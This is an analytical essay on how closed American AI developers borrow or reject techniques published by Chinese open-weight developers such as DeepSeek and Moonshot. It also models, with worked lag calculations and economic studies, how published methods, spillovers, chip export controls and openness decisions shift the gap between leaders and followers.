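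Cursor may not need Moonshot's weights much longer, because it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes. The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Their collaboration could bring a Chinese open developer's methods to an American frontier developer, since Cursor's engineers know Kimi's design in detail and the companies say they are combining their training techniques. However, neither company's announcement identifies a Chinese method in Grok.

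### Microsoft's published choices

The best account from a large American developer is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes a trillion-parameter model that Microsoft trained from scratch. Unlike Cursor, Microsoft used nobody else's weights, and it says that it didn't distil other companies' models. Its citations still show where many of the ideas came from:

| Part of the model | Microsoft's choice | Source of the idea or code |
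|---|---|---|
| First layer | No division into experts | DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Moving tokens between chips | DeepEP | DeepSeek |
| Keeping experts equally busy | Measuring their use across a whole training batch | Alibaba's Qwen team |
| Sending tokens to experts | Compressing them first | Nvidia |
| Attention | Five layers that read only nearby text for each one that reads everything | Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model |

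DeepSeek's DeepEP code affected the size of Microsoft's model. DeepEP requires the lists of numbers it sends between chips to have a length divisible by 512. Microsoft's standard design called for 3,328 numbers, which is 6.5 times 512, so Microsoft reduced the length to 3,072, which is six times 512. Outsiders might spot similar traces in closed models if developers published those models' dimensions.

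Microsoft also tested Chinese methods that it didn't adopt. For example, it kept an older Google-style penalty for balancing use of the experts instead of switching to DeepSeek's method, which adjusts a bonus for each expert. The two worked about equally well once Microsoft measured use across the whole batch.

Another test compared Microsoft's layout, in which only every second layer has experts, with one close to DeepSeek's, which has experts in every layer and a shared expert. To match the quality of the DeepSeek-like layout, Microsoft's layout needed 3% more computation but 18% less training time. Microsoft prioritized training time and kept its own layout. The result depends on Microsoft's chips and software, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek chose badly for its H800s.

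These tests are good evidence that Microsoft takes Chinese research seriously. They also show how hard it is to say whether a developer has "adopted" a rival's design, since Microsoft took some parts and rejected others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may make similar comparisons, but Microsoft's report isn't evidence of what they found.

### Meta's use of outside models

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Meta was working on Avocado, a model it might keep closed. Citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, The Decoder lists Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen among the models that Meta used to train Avocado. Chow and Jiang write in *AI race* that Bloomberg didn't specify which Qwen model.

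How Meta used these models is also unclear from the accounts. It may have trained Avocado on their answers, or used them to filter data or score Avocado's attempts. In each case, Meta could have benefited from open weights without adopting Alibaba's methods. Two of the three models were American, so the accounts are weak evidence of dependence on China in particular.

Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. It distilled Glimmer from its larger proprietary model, Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). Glimmer doesn't divide its parameters among experts, and Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, calls its design similar to Google's Gemma. Glimmer uses grouped-query attention, an older memory-saving method from Google, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026).

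This is weak evidence about the architecture of the closed Muse Spark. A student model can learn from a teacher with a completely different architecture. Glimmer is also small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, where memory is scarce, and splitting the model among experts would not reduce the memory it needs.

### What OpenAI's open models reveal

OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, more than a year after DeepSeek introduced latent attention. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that both models use grouped-query attention instead, and that every second layer reads only the most recent 128 tokens. The card traces this pattern to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The card doesn't mention shared experts or layers that predict several tokens ahead.

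OpenAI's choices nevertheless save a lot of memory. Layers that read only nearby text can discard older keys and values, so only the full-attention layers keep a record that grows with the text. The table compares the two-byte storage each design needs for every additional token in a long text:

| Model | Layers with a growing record | Numbers stored per layer | Total memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|
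| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 576 | 70 KB |
| Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 | 13 | 2,048 | 53 KB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 1,024 | 37 KB |

Both American models store less per token than V3 without using latent attention, which supports the argument that large developers already had other ways to keep the cache small. A company that already has a small cache gains less from switching to latent attention. The smaller caches don't make the American designs better, because V3 keeps information about the whole text in every layer, and gpt-oss-120b is also a much smaller model.

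The gpt-oss models are weaker evidence about OpenAI's closed models. A company that releases weights for anyone to inspect has a reason to leave out its best private methods. The larger gpt-oss model also had to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while a flagship model running in a data centre does not. GPT-5 could be using latent attention, or a better method that OpenAI has never published.

The model card also doesn't mention GRPO. OpenAI says only that it trained the models to reason with techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its closed models. The timing doesn't settle whether OpenAI adopted techniques from DeepSeek either, because OpenAI's first reasoning model came out before R1 but about seven months after DeepSeek published GRPO.

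OpenAI used one older Chinese technique, rotary position embeddings, in its gpt-oss models. These embeddings mark each token's position in a text, and researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced them in 2021. OpenAI extended them to longer texts with YaRN, a method from the open-model community. This is firm evidence that a leading closed developer uses published methods from outside, including Chinese ones. However, rotary embeddings predate the October 2022 chip controls, so the chip shortage can't have produced them.

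### Copying or independent invention

Similar designs don't prove that one developer copied another. For each token, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128 experts and DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256, the same proportion. OpenAI might have taken the ratio from DeepSeek, but it might also have found it through its own tests, since Google's 2017 paper had already described using a few experts out of many.

Even when a design is public, its origin can be hard to determine. fafi25 describes the Indian developer Sarvam both as arriving independently at DeepSeek's architecture and as adopting DeepSeek's approach. DeepSeek's publications saved Sarvam some research if it adopted the approach, but may have saved it none if it arrived at the design independently.

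A citation at least shows that a developer knew about the earlier work, so Microsoft's report is better evidence than a resemblance between two models. But developers sometimes cite a paper because it describes something they already do. A citation is therefore weaker evidence than a change made to fit someone else's code, like Microsoft's change for DeepEP.

### Reuse among open developers

Open developers borrow from each other much more visibly. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Moonshot's Kimi models use DeepSeek's latent attention. DeepSeek has trained a model with the Muon optimiser, according to the Simons Foundation, after Moonshot showed that Muon could work at a very large scale.

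Open developers may appear to borrow more than closed ones mostly because they disclose more. Anyone can find latent attention by inspecting a model's released weights, but outsiders can't check whether Claude or Gemini uses it.

Open developers also publish their reasons for dropping methods. According to fafi25, MiniMax used linear attention, which takes less compute, in an earlier model but returned to ordinary attention because the linear version did poorly on reasoning over several turns of conversation. Alibaba dropped the shared expert from a recent series of Qwen models. Closed developers can learn from these reversals without publishing their own failures.

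## Who gains more from a published technique, the developer with more chips or the one with fewer?

If a published technique helps every developer in the same proportion, the lag between them returns to its original length once they have all adopted it. The developer with more chips gains more if the technique works better at large scale, or if that developer uses its rivals' published methods and keeps its own private. A closed developer can still lose money overall, because the companies that publish techniques also release models that compete with its own.

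### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most compute reach levels that nobody had reached before.

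Older abilities can therefore spread widely while the biggest spenders keep their lead. That conclusion assumes that everyone gets the improvement at the same time. The lag formula shows what happens if they don't. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both sides' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the follower invents a technique worth 1.5 times as much compute:

- Before the technique: ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.
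- When only the follower uses it: ln (10 / 1.5) / ln 15 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.
- When both use it: the gap in effective compute is tenfold again, so the lag returns to 10.2 months.

Both developers are then about 1.8 months ahead of where they would have been without the technique. The measured lag would take most of a year to return to 10.2 months, because the follower first has to catch up with models the leader built before adopting the technique. The lag could therefore be short today even if the leader has already copied the technique.

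A technique that moves two developers ahead by the same number of months can be worth much more money to the one with more chips. If the technique is equivalent to having 50% more chips, a developer with a million chips gains the equivalent of 500,000, which would cost $12.5 billion at $25,000 each. A developer with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 50,000, which would cost $1.25 billion.

### Techniques that work better at large scale

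A technique may also reduce the compute needed by a larger factor for the developer with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models to find out where past efficiency gains came from. Most of the changes they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the newer refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size. But switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy and 29 at a higher one.

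They fitted a curve to each design, where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text) and C is the number of training operations:

- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

When the two losses are equal, the saving is proportional to C^0.28, since 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28. With ten times the compute, the saving is 10^0.28 = 1.9 times as large.

Suppose the follower's new technique multiplies its own effective compute by 1.5 and that of a leader with ten times the compute by 3. The leader's advantage in effective compute then grows from 10 times to 20 times (10 × 3 / 1.5). At the old growth rate, the lag would be 13.3 months. But the follower's gain from the technique also grows as it adds chips. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and other methods improve threefold a year, effective compute now grows about 24-fold a year, and the lag is 11.3 months.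 Compared with not having the technique, the follower has better models but is about a month further behind the leader.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A rises from 5 to 8, a leader with T = 10 goes from 50 to 80. A follower with T = 1 stays at 1, because it has too little compute to benefit from the better algorithms.

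The evidence for gains that grow with scale is still limited. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. They extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since the LSTM. But that estimate falls to 485 or rises to about 36,000 if the difference between the two exponents changes by a quarter.

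It is also unclear how many of the techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot become more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on other studies, counted mixture-of-experts designs as a twofold saving in compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger savings, sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates differ widely, but in both the saving grows with compute. Forethought thinks the same is probably true of reinforcement learning, though it knows of no conclusive test.

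Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* judged that DeepSeek's most important techniques, including latent attention and mixture-of-experts, "work best at scale". A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the three largest advances it identified had all started at tiny scale. These claims are compatible, because researchers can discover a method, such as the Transformer, on a few chips even if it later saves the most compute on many.

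Some methods favour small developers. Forethought mentions a paper claiming that filtering training data helps small training runs but hurts large ones. A developer with more chips would gain nothing from copying such a method for its flagship model.

### How much shared methods have mattered

Shared methods have contributed less to the best models than extra compute has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer.

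The researchers estimate that progress shared across the field had the same effect over the period as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But the compute behind the highest-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, which is an example of the access effect.

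This result suggests that published techniques give the leaders a useful but modest gain. It may understate that gain, because the statistical model assumes that shared methods multiply everyone's compute by the same factor. If the gain grows with scale, the model would attribute part of it to compute. The data also end before reinforcement learning took up a large part of developers' compute, so they provide little evidence about methods such as GRPO.

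### Copying in both directions

Followers often catch up by copying leaders, but leaders can also copy followers, especially those that release their models. Epoch AI cites this as one reason to doubt that copying closes much of a tenfold gap in compute. Researchers also move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral AI, and from universities with few chips to companies with many.

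The exchange of techniques is unequal when only the followers publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that when leaders stop publishing, their methods spread only through leaks, departing employees and independent discovery. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that such secrecy could slow smaller developers considerably, but that they should eventually catch up as long as some progress is shared.

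A simple example shows how much publishing could cost a follower. Suppose the leader and the follower each invent a different technique worth 1.5 times as much compute, and the two techniques can be combined:

| Who publishes | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 10.2 months |
| Both | 2.25 times | 2.25 times | 10.2 months |
| Only the follower | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 12.0 months |

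If only the follower publishes, its lag grows by 1.8 months. The real increase is probably smaller, because techniques often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they tested, the total saving was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold.

A follower also benefits from publishing. Jin and colleagues found that outside developers repeatedly improved on open models, with the best modified versions matching or beating the official releases in every size class. The original developer can learn from those versions, but so can closed leaders.

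There is some evidence that American companies pay attention to Chinese open models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies show only a modest preference for American models over Chinese ones when they refer to models in their papers. American patents hardly ever mention the Chinese models, and Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution is the reason. If so, patents understate how much American companies use these models. But the count covers all references to models, including those that researchers may have only tested.

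### What economists have measured about spillovers

Economists call the benefit one firm gets from another's research a knowledge spillover. Research can also hurt other firms if it helps a competitor take their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured both effects among American firms and found that spillovers were larger. They estimated that the total return to research was at least twice what the firm paying for it received. Smaller firms' research benefited other firms less because more of it was in technological niches. DeepSeek and Moonshot are small companies, but they work on the same problems as OpenAI and Google, so the finding about smaller firms may not apply to them.

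Epoch AI cites another estimate, that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms with similar technology spend 10% more on research. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling those firms' research spending would raise the company's value by roughly 15% to 25%. The estimate gives a sense of scale, though it measures market value rather than model quality. Spillovers of that size are useful but far too small to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

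A firm also needs its own researchers to use what others find, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that university knowledge affected research at established American firms only when it came as inventions or scientists with PhDs, not as papers alone. This would favour the large closed developers, which have many researchers and enough chips to test other people's ideas.

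The importance of absorptive capacity is hard to measure, and firms also do research for other reasons. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues point out in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that American companies began doing research when the country's universities were still behind the world frontier. Those companies can't have done it mainly to absorb the universities' discoveries.

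These effects probably run in the same direction in AI, but their size may differ. The findings cover firms across many industries, where a research result may take years to reach a product. An AI developer can test a rival's method within weeks, and released code and weights are closer to a working invention than to a university paper. Spillovers between AI developers could therefore be faster and larger than the historical averages.

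### When open models undercut closed ones

The open models that give closed developers free research also reduce their pricing power. Cloutier and colleagues describe a common fear among investors that, if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, customers will treat models as interchangeable and the leaders' profit margins will collapse. In August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled in late March.

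So far, the leaders' revenue has grown despite open competitors. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Its revenue might have grown faster without those competitors, but there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much revenue closed developers have lost to them.

Such an estimate would have to weigh savings on compute against revenue lost to competition from open models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and spends $30 billion on compute. A technique that makes its compute 1.5 times as productive lets it do the same work for $20 billion, saving $10 billion. If competition from open models forces it to cut prices by 20% and its sales volume doesn't change, it loses $10 billion in revenue and is no better off. A larger price cut leaves it worse off,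 unless lower prices bring in enough new business.

The developer may not keep the whole $10 billion either. Its closed rivals can read the same paper, and if they all cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Any of them could instead spend the savings on better models, so one closed developer gains an advantage over another only if it adopts the technique sooner or uses it better.

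Open models threaten some kinds of business more than others. Pilz and colleagues point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling, above which a better model adds little. For example, a cheap model may already catch most of the harmful phrases a content filter needs to find. Followers catch up on such tasks, so price matters more. In trading or lawsuits, where being slightly better than an opponent can decide the outcome, customers have reason to keep paying for the best model. A closed developer that mainly sells difficult work is therefore more likely to gain more from open models than it loses to them.

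### What the chip controls do to the exchange

The chip controls could increase the American lead through uptake as well as through scarcity. Suppose the controls halve a follower's compute, and the shortage leads it to find a technique worth a factor of 1.5 that nobody would otherwise have found:

| Situation | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls and no technique | 1 | 10 | 10.2 months |
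| Controls, technique kept private | 0.75 | 10 | 11.5 months |
| Controls, technique published | 0.75 | 15 | 13.3 months |

In the last row, the controls have added 3.1 months to the lag. Of these, 1.3 come from the follower's slower progress and 1.8 from the leader's use of the technique. If the technique were worth a factor of two, it would make up for the missing chips and the follower's progress wouldn't slow, but the lag would still be 13.3 months once the leader adopted it. Critics who say the controls have spurred Chinese innovation and supporters who say they have protected the American lead could then both be right.

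But the shortage may leave American developers with less to adopt, because Chinese developers can test fewer ideas at large scale. It could also push Chinese researchers towards methods that are less useful to developers with more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods may have favoured large scale because developers were building ever larger models. By the same reasoning, researchers with few chips might mostly find methods that help small models. Jin and colleagues observed that Chinese research shifted towards compression and adaptation methods that need little compute after the 2022 controls, which is consistent with this reasoning.

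Chinese developers could also decide to publish less. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cited them, and found that firms did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. If American companies visibly profit from Chinese papers, Chinese companies have more reason to keep their next results private.

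Alibaba has already become partly closed. It has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, and in April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that it was closing more of them. Other companies have become more open. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Economic models of openness suggest why a company might change course. In Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a developer sells access to a business customer that adapts the model for its own users, and a rival arrives later. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. The best policy depends on how much the customer learns from using the first model:

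- If it learns little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but restricts openness to stop the customer from switching.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and opens up again, though not fully, because the customer's experience now gives it a reason to stay.

Alibaba may be in the middle case, since it sells cloud services to business customers it wants to keep. But the model covers customers' costs and leaves out copying by rivals, which would give a developer another reason to stay closed. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) reduces openness to a single number between 0 and 1, which is too simple for the uptake claim because a developer can release weights without explaining its methods.

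Other pressures favour openness. Jin and colleagues note that President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A chip shortage can also be a reason to release weights, since a developer that can't serve all its customers can still win users if companies with more chips run its model.

If Chinese developers kept releasing weights but stopped writing papers, closed developers could still see the models' architecture. But they would learn much less about how the models were trained, because methods such as GRPO and MuonClip don't show up in the weights.
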